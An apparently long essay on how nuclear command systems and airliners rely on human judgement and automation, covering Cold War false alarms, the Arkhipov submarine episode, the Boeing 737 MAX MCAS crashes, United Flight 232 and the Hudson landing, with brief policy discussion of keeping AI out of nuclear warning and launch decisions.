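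They did so by checking sources other than the display. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that they reviewed the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and found no sign of an attack in either. Low political tension also made them sceptical. Even so, the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

In June 1980 the fault was a 47-cent computer chip. NORAD continuously sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly as a check that the lines were working. The chip inserted stray 2s into it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed on 3 June from declassified records:

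| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | The display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | Its duty controller sends crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's command centre calls a first-level conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon raises the conference to the second level, which brings in senior commanders |
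| 02:51 | The Pacific command's airborne post takes off |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |

The procedures stopped the error before anyone convened the third-level conference, which would have included the president. But they worked slowly, and staff kept escalating for ten minutes after NORAD had called the information false. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false missile counts appeared again, this time starting with a count of 2,000 at Strategic Air Command, which again had its crews start their engines.

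American officers at least had practice. They held 1,500 to 2,000 first-level conferences a year, roughly four or five a day, and judged that fewer than 100 a year involved a possible threat to North America. This gave them far more experience than Bainbridge's operator gets on a plant that hardly ever fails. But frequent practice can also make people careless. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* records that after the 1979 alarm Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about handling such alerts.

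In a 1980 memo that Time later reported, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that the automated warnings would mislead people again, but that there was no chance anyone would take an irreversible step because of them. He was relying on several command centres with access to different sensors, not on any particular officer's exceptional judgement.

### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

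Vasili Arkhipov is the other officer people credit with saving the world. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft hunted down the Soviet submarine B-59, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was on board with its captain, Valentin Savitsky. In the usual version, firing the torpedo required the consent of three senior officers, and Arkhipov alone refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* repeats this version but warns that the details are controversial.

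The testimony is less clear-cut. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the radio intercept team, says the crisis happened while the submarine was underwater. He describes temperatures above 45°C, officers fainting, and explosions that the Americans meant as signals to surface. Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, which mentions no vote, Savitsky then controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

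Other submariners described a second crisis, after B-59 had surfaced. An American aircraft swept over with searchlights and fired past the submarine. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine, told the National Security Archive (2022) that Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. In his account, Arkhipov was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Neither Ketov nor the surviving crew members who told similar stories had witnessed that exchange. According to Peace News, the historian Serhii Plokhy combines the two episodes and has Savitsky preparing the torpedo twice.

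Arkhipov's only known public account is a talk he gave in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says that the searchlights left the captain physically unable to give orders, and that once the captain could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past them. Arkhipov doesn't mention a veto or any part he played himself. But he was also defending the navy against a newspaper story about the torpedo, so his silence is only weak evidence that he didn't intervene.

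If Ketov's version is roughly right, the rescue depended partly on a blocked stairway and on where Arkhipov was standing. He may well have been calmer than Savitsky, the captain, but he could also see the American signal lamp. The submarine's designers and commanders had done much less to prevent the use of a nuclear weapon. Savitsky had one on board, no contact with headquarters and, according to the National Security Archive (2012), oral instructions to use the weapon if an American attack holed the hull.

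### The power to refuse

Governments have tried to prevent any officer from launching a nuclear weapon alone. Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must act together. Electronic locks keep a weapon from arming until its crew receives a code from higher command. However, each person whose action is needed can still refuse an order to launch.

A little arithmetic shows what this asymmetry buys and what it costs. Suppose that a launch requires n people, that each would go along with a mistaken order with probability a, and that each would refuse a genuine one with probability r. If they decide independently, then

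chance that a mistaken order succeeds = aⁿ

chance that a genuine order fails = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With a and r both at 0.1, one person would carry out 10% of mistaken orders and block 10% of genuine ones. Two people would carry out 1% of mistaken orders and block 19% of genuine ones. Three people would carry out 0.1% of mistaken orders and block about 27% of genuine ones. Two officers who read the same false display may make the same mistake, in which case the second adds little protection.

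This kind of discretion works in only one direction, like the seaman's right on an aircraft carrier to abort a landing but not to order one to proceed. It is easier to defend than discretion in general because a refusal can do harm only when the attack or the order is genuine, and on almost every day neither is. Strategic Air Command also gave its duty controller some freedom to escalate, but only through steps he could reverse, such as starting engines.

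Good judgement is hard to recognise when the alarms all turn out to be false. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right in 1979, 1980 and 1983. He would also not have warned of a real attack, and an enemy who knew this might have been tempted to launch one.

Deterrence works by convincing an enemy that an attack will bring retaliation. In a simple model, an attacker expects to gain G from attacking and to lose L if the victim retaliates. The attacker holds back when q·L > G, where q is the probability of retaliation. Every likely refusal to retaliate lowers q. If the loss would be 100 times the gain, a probability of just over 1% is enough, and the defender can tolerate many refusals. A government that expects few of its weapons to survive a first strike, or that thinks its enemy is willing to take large risks, will want q much closer to 1.

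The Soviet leadership took that route within two years of Petrov's alarm. Imbrie and Buchanan describe the Perimeter system in *Hitting the Books*. In a crisis, it would check for signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors and radiation, and then test its links to the General Staff. If the links had failed, it would bypass the normal chain of command and leave the launch decision to a junior officer in a bunker. That officer could still refuse, though he would have had little information beyond what the system gave him.

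Roger Fisher, an American expert on negotiation, wanted to make refusal more likely. He proposed placing the launch codes in a capsule near the heart of an officer who would accompany the president, so that the president would have to kill him to get them. A friend at the Pentagon objected that the president "might never push the button". Fisher wanted the president to hesitate, but the hesitation that might stop a mistaken launch would also weaken the threat of a deliberate one, which might not deter anyone if a president could never bring himself to carry it out.

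### When the person sees only what the machine shows

Official policy has concentrated on the final decision to use nuclear weapons. As US secretary of state, Antony Blinken said that AI should not be in the loop or decide how and when to use a nuclear weapon. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. Messmer argued in 2025 for extending that agreement to every nuclear-armed state or, failing that, for governments to make their own declarations.

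A promise about the launch decision doesn't cover how leaders learn that an attack is coming. Messmer thinks AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time, but she worries about false alarms because developers have very little data from real nuclear crises to train it on. Designers must also trade off missed attacks against false alarms. According to Imbrie and Buchanan, some analysts think Chinese planners worry most about detecting an attack too late. A warning system designed around that worry would produce more false alarms, which the person receiving the warnings would have to catch.

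The 1980 alarms give reason to doubt that this person would be enough. Staff gave weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see data from some of the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. Their checklists had no entry for a machine that was behaving inexplicably, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* observes that they apparently did not feel free to add one. Even without automation bias, a call to NORAD might not have helped if the display had shown an AI system's assessment of the whole situation and nobody there understood how the system had produced it.

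Leveson's general theory of accidents leads to the same concern. Anyone who controls a process acts on a mental picture of it, and accidents often follow when that picture is wrong. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she describes a Navy pilot who followed instructions to aim a dummy missile at another aircraft and fire it. He did not know that the software could substitute a missile in a better position, and it fired a live one. Good judgement would not have helped him, because he could see nothing wrong.

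She recommends simplifying nuclear command systems, using hardware instead of software where engineers can verify it more thoroughly, isolating critical systems from outside networks, and excluding AI, which she believes cannot be trusted enough. Where complexity is unavoidable, she wants engineers to analyse how components that each work correctly could combine to cause harm. Analysts who did this for the American missile defence system in 2005 described, in disguised form, an operator who switched off every rule for marking old radar tracks as inactive. A mistaken "weapons free" command could then prepare a launcher to fire when there was no threat, even though every part was working as specified.

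Leveson credits conservative engineering for most of the safety record so far, although she doubts that the Pentagon will stay with it. The American alarms only partly fit her argument. Separate sensors exposed the errors, but a clever method of testing the lines had made it possible for a faulty chip to trigger a false warning of attack.

Petrov needed a second view, not just a simpler system, to tell whether the flashes over Montana were missiles. Without one, he relied on his idea of how a war would start. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently added a second view the following year by assigning a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from another angle. Sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once, so duty officers could then compare the two views.

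## The rule against needing an exceptional pilot, and the Boeing 737 MAX

American law does not allow an airliner's design to depend on exceptional pilots. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.143 General* (2014) requires that a crew be able to move smoothly from any flight condition to any other "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this and similar rules. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

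### What the rule requires

The rule applies under any probable operating conditions, including the sudden failure of the most critical engine, the failure of a second engine on aircraft with three or more, and changes of configuration such as extending the speed brakes.

Of the three qualities, only strength has numerical limits. During the tests, moving the nose up or down may take at most 75 pounds of force on the controls for a short time with both hands, 50 pounds with one hand, or 10 pounds for longer. The aircraft must start as close as possible to being in trim, which means it holds its attitude without pressure on the controls.

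The rule does not define exceptional skill or alertness, so test pilots largely have to judge what counts as exceptional. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, pointed out in its final report on the first crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), that test pilots are normally exceptional themselves. They train to imitate an average crew, and FAA pilots with airline experience also evaluate each new aircraft. KNKT still wanted the FAA and manufacturers to re-examine their assumptions about an average crew's skill and knowledge.

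The FAA's *Human Factors* lists fifteen sections of the airliner rules that prohibit designs needing exceptional abilities, including those on landing and emergency exits. The section most relevant to the MAX covers automatic systems that help stabilise an aircraft. If one fails, pilots must be able to counter the failure initially without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by overriding it with ordinary movements of the controls. The section does not mention alertness, although a failure can be very hard to identify even when it is easy to remedy once identified.

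### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing corrected the handling partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to KNKT, Boeing needed MCAS to meet handling requirements that included part of § 25.143 itself. Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel enough like the older 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training.

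MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing designed MCAS so that this would not stop it.

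The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. It therefore could not check a reading against the other sensor, the way Soviet duty officers could later check an alarm against a second satellite.

Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6° of stabiliser movement. After flight tests, it raised the low-speed limit to 2.5°, out of a physical maximum of 4.2° in the nose-down direction. Two uncorrected activations could then move the stabiliser to that maximum.

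### The pilots in the safety analysis

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity. That rating allowed a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, whereas the next grade, "hazardous", would have allowed one in 10 million. It also meant that Boeing did not have to do the detailed analyses that trace how individual faults could cause a failure. KNKT thought those analyses would have revealed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

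The rating depended on what pilots would do, which made their response a credited action. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out the assumptions Boeing described to the NTSB. Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, immediately trim away any extra force and follow the procedures they had memorised. It also assumed that countering the failure would require no exceptional skill or strength, although manufacturers are legally expected to demonstrate this.

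Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator, but its engineers produced the failure by moving the stabiliser directly. In service, a faulty sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and make the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. The simulator pilots experienced none of this. The NTSB records that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing increased the range of MCAS, but KNKT found that no test had included the full 2.5° of stabiliser movement. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and decided that these would be no worse than one, because the crew would trim out each movement.

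Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that crews would respond within three seconds. In that time MCAS would move the stabiliser by 0.81°, or 0.27° a second. At this rate the full 2.5° takes

2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds.

On the two flights that crashed, MCAS first activated for ten and nine seconds, so the crews had to deal with about three times as much stabilizer movement as they would have if they had responded within three seconds.

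The assumption was partly right. The captain of the first aircraft to crash pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. KNKT concluded that he was reacting to the increasing force on the column, not to MCAS. Pilots may notice within three seconds that the nose is dropping but take much longer to find out why.

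### The flight that landed

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a nearly new 737 MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta. Engineers had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor because of earlier faults, and the replacement read about 21° too high. The stick shaker started at take-off and continued for the whole 96-minute flight. The captain, who had discussed the repair with an engineer beforehand, gave control to the first officer and worked out that his own instruments were wrong.

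KNKT's investigators gave the third pilot travelling in the cockpit a smaller part than the popular account, which credits him with diagnosing the problem. While the captain was looking down to get a checklist, the third pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. After the stabiliser had moved automatically three times, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain then decided that the stabiliser was running away and switched off its electric motor. When he later switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The third pilot also raised the possibility of returning to Denpasar, and he helped to watch the flight path and make sure nobody skipped a checklist item.

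The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach the solution, and MCAS activated 12 times in that period. The captain then continued to Jakarta because the aircraft was controllable, the weather was good and none of his checklists included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Continuing was unusual. Boeing had records of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a 737's stick shaker had activated during or shortly after take-off, and only five of them had continued to their destination.

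In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. He left out the stick shaker, which he thought was a result of the faulty readings, as well as the runaway stabiliser and the switches that had stopped it. By then the switches were back in their normal position. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments, ran a test and released the aircraft. The procedures for the logged faults could not have revealed the misaligned sensor. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have led the engineers to a procedure that could, but a software error disabled the alert on aircraft without an optional display.

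The captain also reported to the company that automatic trim had been "running to the wrong direction". The manager on duty, who was in Saudi Arabia, thought this was an everyday fault. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

Because the crew handled it successfully, a dangerous failure looked like several minor ones. Under Indonesian rules the flight was a serious incident that KNKT should have investigated, but nobody at the airline recognised it as one. The captain's incomplete log entry broke the reporting rules, though he was trying to describe the effects of a system that did not appear in his manuals.

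A calculation with invented numbers shows how much reporting matters. Suppose that crews who encounter a hidden hazard recover with probability s, and that a recovery leads somebody to discover the hazard with probability r. If the encounters are independent and every crash reveals the hazard, the probability that people learn of it from a crash is

(1 − s) / (1 − s + s·r).

If crews recover nine times in ten and every recovery exposes the hazard, the probability that a crash exposes it first is 10%. If only one recovery in ten exposes it, that probability rises to about 53%. If no recovery does, a crash will eventually expose the hazard, and better crews can only postpone that crash. An airline that benefits from skilled recoveries therefore needs to investigate them almost as seriously as crashes.

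### The flights that crashed

The crew of Lion Air 610 took over the aircraft on the morning of 29 October. The cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of the faults in the log. The stick shaker activated as the aircraft left the runway, and MCAS pushed the nose down once the flaps were up. Nobody had told the crew that MCAS existed. They extended the flaps again, which stopped it for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

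The captain countered the nose-down trim with the trim switches while the first officer looked for the checklist on unreliable airspeed and read it out. Air traffic controllers, who did not know it was an emergency, gave the crew eight heading changes. The captain then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. The stabiliser was at 5.4 trim units, and the captain had mostly kept it near or above 5. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. KNKT's account of the flight data shows what followed.

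| Time (UTC) | Who or what moved the stabiliser | Trim afterwards (units) | First officer's pull on the column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not given |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 | Not given |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 | 65 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 | Not given |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 |
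| 23:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 | Not given |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 |

The first officer trimmed for two more seconds, for a total of about 10 seconds of nose-up trim against roughly 24 seconds of nose-down trim from MCAS. His pull on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 that the rule allows in testing. The recording ended at 23:31:54, and all 189 people on board died.

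Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive in which it described the effects of a faulty sensor and told MAX pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 apparently began that procedure. The preliminary findings show that their left sensor read about 59° higher than the right one. After two activations of MCAS, the pilots discussed the switches that cut off the stabiliser's motor, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column, and they found that trimming by hand did not work. The data show two brief nose-up trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which indicates that the motor was on again. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS activated once more and the nose went down. All 157 people on board died.

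### Would better pilots have saved them?

Better flying would probably have saved Lion Air 610. The previous crew had landed the same aircraft with the same fault, and the captain of 610 kept it under control as long as he used enough trim. If he had explained this when he handed over control, the first officer might have done the same. The first officer's training records contained repeated remarks about his difficulty handling the aircraft. He also took minutes to find a checklist listed on the handbook's cover, and he should have known its opening steps by heart. KNKT included the two pilots' poor coordination in its explanation of the accident.

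The comparison with the previous crew is weaker evidence against the pilots than it looks, because that crew had a third pilot to warn them of the dive and a captain who knew about the repair. Pilots had also learned to recognise a runaway stabiliser, which typically moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped when they trimmed and started again five seconds later. The pilots of Ethiopian 302 seem to have used the right switches and still lost control, so it is harder to say what better pilots would have achieved.

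Pilots also differ in how they cope with several warnings at once. Clint Balog, who teaches human performance in aviation at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Daily Herald that some stay focused through an almost unlimited number of warnings. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

An aircraft must not need exceptional pilots under the rule, so evidence that only outstanding crews could have landed the two aircraft would count against Boeing. A defender of the design would have to show that an ordinary crew could reliably have recovered and that these crews fell below that standard. The first officer's record partly supports the second claim. It is also a reason to criticise the airline, which responded to his difficulties with extra briefings that did not work. But the FAA had approved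 the MAX for every airline that would fly it, including those with weak training.

The required reliability is very high. KNKT estimated that a sensor failed about once in a million flight hours in the MAX fleet, a rough figure based on very little data. Regulators' usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours. If a failed sensor destroys the aircraft unless the crew recovers, then crews must recover with probability c, where

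0.000001 × (1 − c) ≤ 0.000000001,

so c must be at least 0.999, which leaves no room for relying on exceptional skill. One of the three crews succeeded. Three cases are too few to estimate c, but they are hard to reconcile with a value of 0.999.

### What has changed since

Boeing has changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can overcome with the control column. Boeing also promised new manuals and training. The software changes would have helped all crews equally, whatever their skill.

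The NTSB was more concerned about the method of analysis, which manufacturers were still using for other aircraft. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA. The FAA should require Boeing and every other manufacturer of airliners certified in the United States to consider all the alerts that might accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It should alert foreign regulators to the problem, develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and add those methods to its rules. It should also set standards for systems that show pilots which action matters most when several warnings appear together, and then require airliners to have them. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA initially replied that it would review the recommendations.

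A joint study by the FAA and industry had identified much of the problem in 2002, when it reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. By 2019, the NTSB thought more rigorous methods probably existed. But the FAA's 2024 guidance on system safety still puts no numbers on crew errors and allows credit for ordinary crew actions.

The FAA has since applied the exceptional-skill test to light-sport aircraft, small aircraft used mostly for recreation and training. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 22.105* (2025), published in July 2025 and still in place at the end of August 2026, these aircraft must not "require exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". The section doesn't define these terms and, unlike the airliner rule, sets no limits in pounds on the strength a pilot may need.

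## United Airlines Flight 232 and other rescues by aircrews

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, lost all its flight controls at 37,000 feet. The crew had no procedure to follow because the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had thought such a failure too unlikely to need one. They still brought the aircraft to a runway at Sioux City, Iowa, where it broke up and caught fire. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. Boeing, by contrast, had analysed the failure behind the 737 MAX crashes but misjudged how crews would respond to it.

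### Flying on two throttles

Hydraulic pressure moves a DC-10's control surfaces. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems and could fly and land on any one of them, but the pilots could not move the surfaces by hand if all three failed. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the fan disk of the tail engine broke apart about an hour after take-off from Denver. Fragments cut the lines of two systems in the tail, and the break-up tore away parts of the third, whose pumps were mounted on that engine.

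The aircraft began a descending turn to the right. The captain, Al Haynes, reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings came level. From then on the crew steered by running the two wing engines at different power levels, and climbed or descended by changing their total power. The nose kept rising and falling in a cycle of about a minute, called a phugoid, which pilots normally suppress without noticing. Thrust changes could need 20 to 40 seconds to take effect, so the crew had to anticipate each swing, and a late correction close to the ground was useless.

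An off-duty United pilot who trained and checked DC-10 crews happened to be in first class and offered to help. Haynes invited him to the cockpit, where he arrived 13 minutes after the failure and took over the throttles, one in each hand. The crew radioed the airline's maintenance base, but it had no instructions that they did not already have.

Left turns were difficult, so Haynes accepted a closed runway that was shorter than the one controllers had intended for him. In the last 20 seconds the aircraft was flying at about 215 knots and descending at 1,620 feet a minute. The right wing dropped just before touchdown and hit the ground first. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died of his injuries a month later. Emergency workers said their training had helped greatly. They had rehearsed an accident with about 90 casualties in 1987 and held another drill the month before the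 crash.

United's mechanics had missed a chance to prevent the accident. When they last inspected the disk, 760 flights earlier, it had a crack about half an inch long that they should have been able to detect. The NTSB gave the probable cause as United's failure to take enough account of human limitations in its inspections. Inspectors generally worked alone with little supervision, so the flight's safety had depended on one person's alertness long before it depended on Haynes. The board recommended that a second person check critical parts.

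### What other crews could do

The investigators programmed a simulator to behave like the damaged aircraft and asked airline captains, instructors and test pilots to fly it. The pilots could control the speed, the touchdown point, the direction or the rate of descent, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. Landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event". The NTSB concluded that training would not have helped a crew to land successfully, and that the performance of Haynes's crew "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

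The aircraft was difficult to land mainly because it responded slowly, which practice could not change. The crew's skill still mattered despite the simulator results, because it kept the aircraft in the air for 44 minutes and got it to an airport where rescuers were waiting. But a safety case that assumed a safe landing would have been wrong, even with Haynes and the instructor aboard every DC-10.

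### Why the backups failed together

Haynes later recalled the argument that any knowledgeable person would "unequivocally conclude that the failure mode would not occur". *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains where engineers get such confidence. Nobody can test a component for the billion hours in the regulators' limit, but engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of a part and its backup. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that both will fail in that period is 1 in 100 million, provided that the two failures are independent.

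A small exception can ruin this calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three hydraulic systems fails once in 10,000 flights, and that once in 10 million flights a single event destroys all three. Then

chance of losing all three ≈ 0.0001³ + 0.0000001 = 0.000000000001 + 0.0000001.

The second term is 100,000 times the first, so adding a fourth system that the same event would also destroy would barely change the total. The NTSB similarly saw no inherent advantage in giving airliners more hydraulic systems of the same kind. It wanted a backup with a different source of power.

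Douglas, which built the DC-10, had tried to keep the hydraulic systems independent by running their lines along different routes, and in 1970 it told the FAA that the failure of one engine was extremely unlikely to endanger the rest of the aircraft. Later failures should have cast doubt on that claim. Between 1976 and 1983, airlines recorded 52 engine disk failures in which parts escaped from the engine, and 15 of them caused significant or severe damage. In 1981, a failure in the tail engine of a Lockheed L-1011 disabled three of its four hydraulic systems. In 1985, a Boeing 747 in Japan lost all four after a faulty repair gave way, and more than 500 people died.

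Backups can also fail together because they share an environment. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747. Pilots considered this so unlikely that they had learned to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Maintenance errors can also make backups fail together. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 whose mechanics left the same seals out of the oil lines on all three engines. Engineers try to avoid shared weaknesses by giving the backup a different design, and experiments suggest that this helps, but less than full independence would.

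More backups can make an aircraft less safe if a failing part damages the parts around it. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a flight, and 1 in 10 failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The results below follow from his example.

| Chance per flight | Two engines | Four engines |
|---|---|---|
| Every engine fails | 1% | 0.01% |
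| At least one engine explodes | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Either disaster | 2.8% | 3.9% |

Extra engines almost remove the first danger and nearly double the second. Real engines are far more reliable, but Boeing has used the same reasoning to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines than with more.

Some of the remaining risk then passes to the crew. A backup needs a device to detect the first failure and switch over, and that device can fail too. If engineers gave it a backup, they would need another device to manage the pair, and so on. Giving the job to a pilot formally ends the regress, because the FAA assesses crews separately from aircraft. Downer points out that this helps to prove the aircraft reliable without necessarily making it safer. In the same year as Flight 232, the pilots of a British Midland 737 with one failing engine shut down the working one and crashed near Kegworth in England.

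Flight 232 differed because nobody had assigned the loss of all three hydraulic systems to the crew. They had to handle it because the analysis had left it out. Neither assigning a failure to a crew nor leaving it out of the analysis gives them the training or controls they need to handle it.

Airliners generally turn out about as safe as regulators predict, which Downer attributes mainly to new designs closely resembling old ones with long records. He does not conclude that backups are useless. His argument matters more for technologies without long records that rely more heavily on multiplying the failure probabilities of backup systems.

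### Turning the improvisation into equipment

Douglas's remedy was a valve in the third hydraulic system. If the fluid falls below a set level, the valve closes and cuts off the lines in the tail, which saves the remaining fluid for the rest of the aircraft. The crew can still use some of the ailerons, which bank the aircraft, and adjust the stabiliser at half its usual speed. The FAA required the valve on every DC-10 by July 1991. It protects against a repeat of the tail-engine failure, but the NTSB noted that it adds no protection if a wing engine causes the damage.

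Bill Burcham, the chief propulsion engineer at NASA's Dryden centre, wanted to make the crew's method usable. Tucker (1999) recounts in *Touchdown* that Burcham sketched the idea on a cocktail napkin during an airline flight in late summer 1989. A computer would adjust the engines many times faster and more precisely than a pilot could. The pilot would set a direction and a climb or descent with the ordinary autopilot controls, and the computer would work out the thrust and damp the phugoid.

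NASA landed an F-15 fighter using only engine thrust for control, then tested the method on the MD-11, the successor to the DC-10. On 29 August 1995 Gordon Fullerton, a research pilot and former astronaut, made what NASA calls the first landing of a transport aircraft under engine power alone. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System Using Only Engine Thrust* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) describes the tests. The MD-11 needed only new software. In 25 hours of flying, it made three landings without its normal controls, and at altitude the thrust control system worked for 25 minutes with all the hydraulics depressurised.

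The results from pilots who were not experts in the system were more telling. Sixteen visiting pilots tried it, and all of them succeeded on their first approach when the computer followed the airport's landing beam. When steering by hand in turbulence, newcomers needed three or four attempts. In a simulator, Burcham and colleagues disabled all the hydraulics and gave two pilots who had never seen the system only written instructions. The pilots flew back to Los Angeles and came within 20 feet of the runway, but the aircraft floated too far along it and they broke off the landing. Even so, the software let first-time users nearly complete a manoeuvre that pilots could not be trained to perform without it.

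Airlines did not adopt the system, which by 2004 had not gone beyond these demonstrations. Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files* says it is still not a standard feature, because total loss of the controls is so rare that the cost is hard to justify. Its supporters in the American pilots' union told Aviation Today (2004) that a few hundred lines of code would cost less than filling the aircraft with fuel. They counted 1,098 deaths in accidents where crews had used engine thrust to steer or could have done so. Both figures overstate the case for the system, because some of those aircraft may have been too badly damaged for any method to save them, and a certified product with warnings, displays and a safe way of switching it on costs more than a demonstration program.

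Another crew had to improvise in November 2003, when a missile hit a DHL cargo Airbus A300 near Baghdad and destroyed its hydraulics. The pilots returned to the airport using only engine thrust to control the aircraft, and ran off the runway into sand. According to Aviation Today, they had daylight, clear weather and an aircraft that responds unusually well to its throttles. NASA had expected, based on its trials, that an average crew working the throttles by hand would probably fail to reach a runway.

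### Reason's ingredients and the Hudson

The DHL captain had one advantage over Haynes, which was that he knew about Sioux City. Reason's analysis of heroic recoveries helps to show why that mattered. As AeroSafety World summarises it, he sorted the ingredients into three groups:

- For hazards that have happened before and will happen again, organisations need to identify the threat, train people in countermeasures and help them notice in time that it has arrived.
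- For hazards that are possible but unlikely, much depends on "irreplaceable people" and on choosing the right way to decide, whether by intuition, by rule, by comparing options or by inventing something new.
- For any emergency, he valued general qualities such as "realistic optimism", the stubborn belief that things will turn out all right.

Haynes had to invent a method for controlling his aircraft. By 2003 the DHL captain could remember one, so he had less to improvise. Publishing what a crew did takes little effort and makes the next rescue depend less on heroism.

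Reason believed that Haynes's personality and his management of the cockpit were the key to the rescue on Flight 232. The NTSB gave some of the credit to United's training in cockpit resource management, which teaches crews to share information and use all the help available. One flight is not enough evidence to determine how much each contributed. The question matters to airlines because they can train every pilot but cannot teach Haynes's temperament. Optimism is an especially doubtful explanation because crews who stayed hopeful but died could not describe it afterwards.

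The best-known rescue of recent decades took place on 15 January 2009, when US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York. Both engines of the Airbus A320 lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger considered returning to LaGuardia or diverting to Teterboro in New Jersey, then landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision. All 155 people on board survived.

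The NTSB used simulator trials to test whether Sullenberger could have reached a runway. Its test pilots knew the engines would fail and turned towards an airport the moment they did. They landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable attempts. In one further attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and decide what to do, and did not reach the runway. One attempt is very little evidence about the effect of the delay, but the other 15 already support Sullenberger's decision not to turn back. Even pilots who knew the failure was coming had only about an even chance of reaching a runway, and failing would probably have meant crashing in a crowded city.

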